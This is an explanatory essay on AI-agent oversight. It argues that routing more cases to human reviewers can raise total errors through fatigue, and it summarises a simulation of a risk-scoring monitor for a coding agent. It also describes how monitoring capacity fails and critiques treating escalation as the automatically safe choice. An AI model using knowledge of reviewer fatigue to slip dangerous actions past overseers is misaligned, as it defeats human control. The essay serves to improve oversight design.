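Sending more cases to human reviewers can increase total errors if it overloads them. Many designs do this whenever a guarantee is hard to meet, because they treat human review as the safe option. Suppose a judge settles 430 of 1,000 cases with 20% errors, and reviewers make 10% errors on the other 570. The pipeline makes 86 + 57 = 143 errors. If the operator tightens the judge's limit to 10%, it might settle only 200 cases, with 20 errors. If the extra work raises the reviewers' error rate to 25%, they make 200 errors on the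 remaining 800 cases, and the total rises to 220, even though the judge meets its guarantee both times.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect for a coding agent. Turan labelled 125 proposed actions by hand, most of them deliberately difficult. A language model gives each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

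| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything for review was never the safest choice, but even the best threshold missed many dangerous cases. Adding review capacity helped more than improving the threshold. With a capacity of 25, choosing the best threshold reduced misses from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity reduced them to 22%.

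This is a simulation without human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to people, and the result follows largely from that assumption. Real reviewers make mistakes when fresh, recover after a break and may tire at different rates. Turan also reports only moderate agreement about which actions are risky, but that agreement was among three personas played by a language model. The simulation is a good reason to measure fatigue, but the 64% and 72% figures shouldn't be used as settings.

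*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a heavy review load can make reviewers less careful long before any failure is visible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time, rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. Disagreement may fall because reviewers have become less careful or because the agent has improved. To tell which, an operator could mix in actions known to be harmful, which won't be carried out, and compare how many the reviewers catch early and late in a normal shift. The same test would give the reviewers' error rate at the workload created by the judge's threshold, which the operator needs to know before choosing that threshold.
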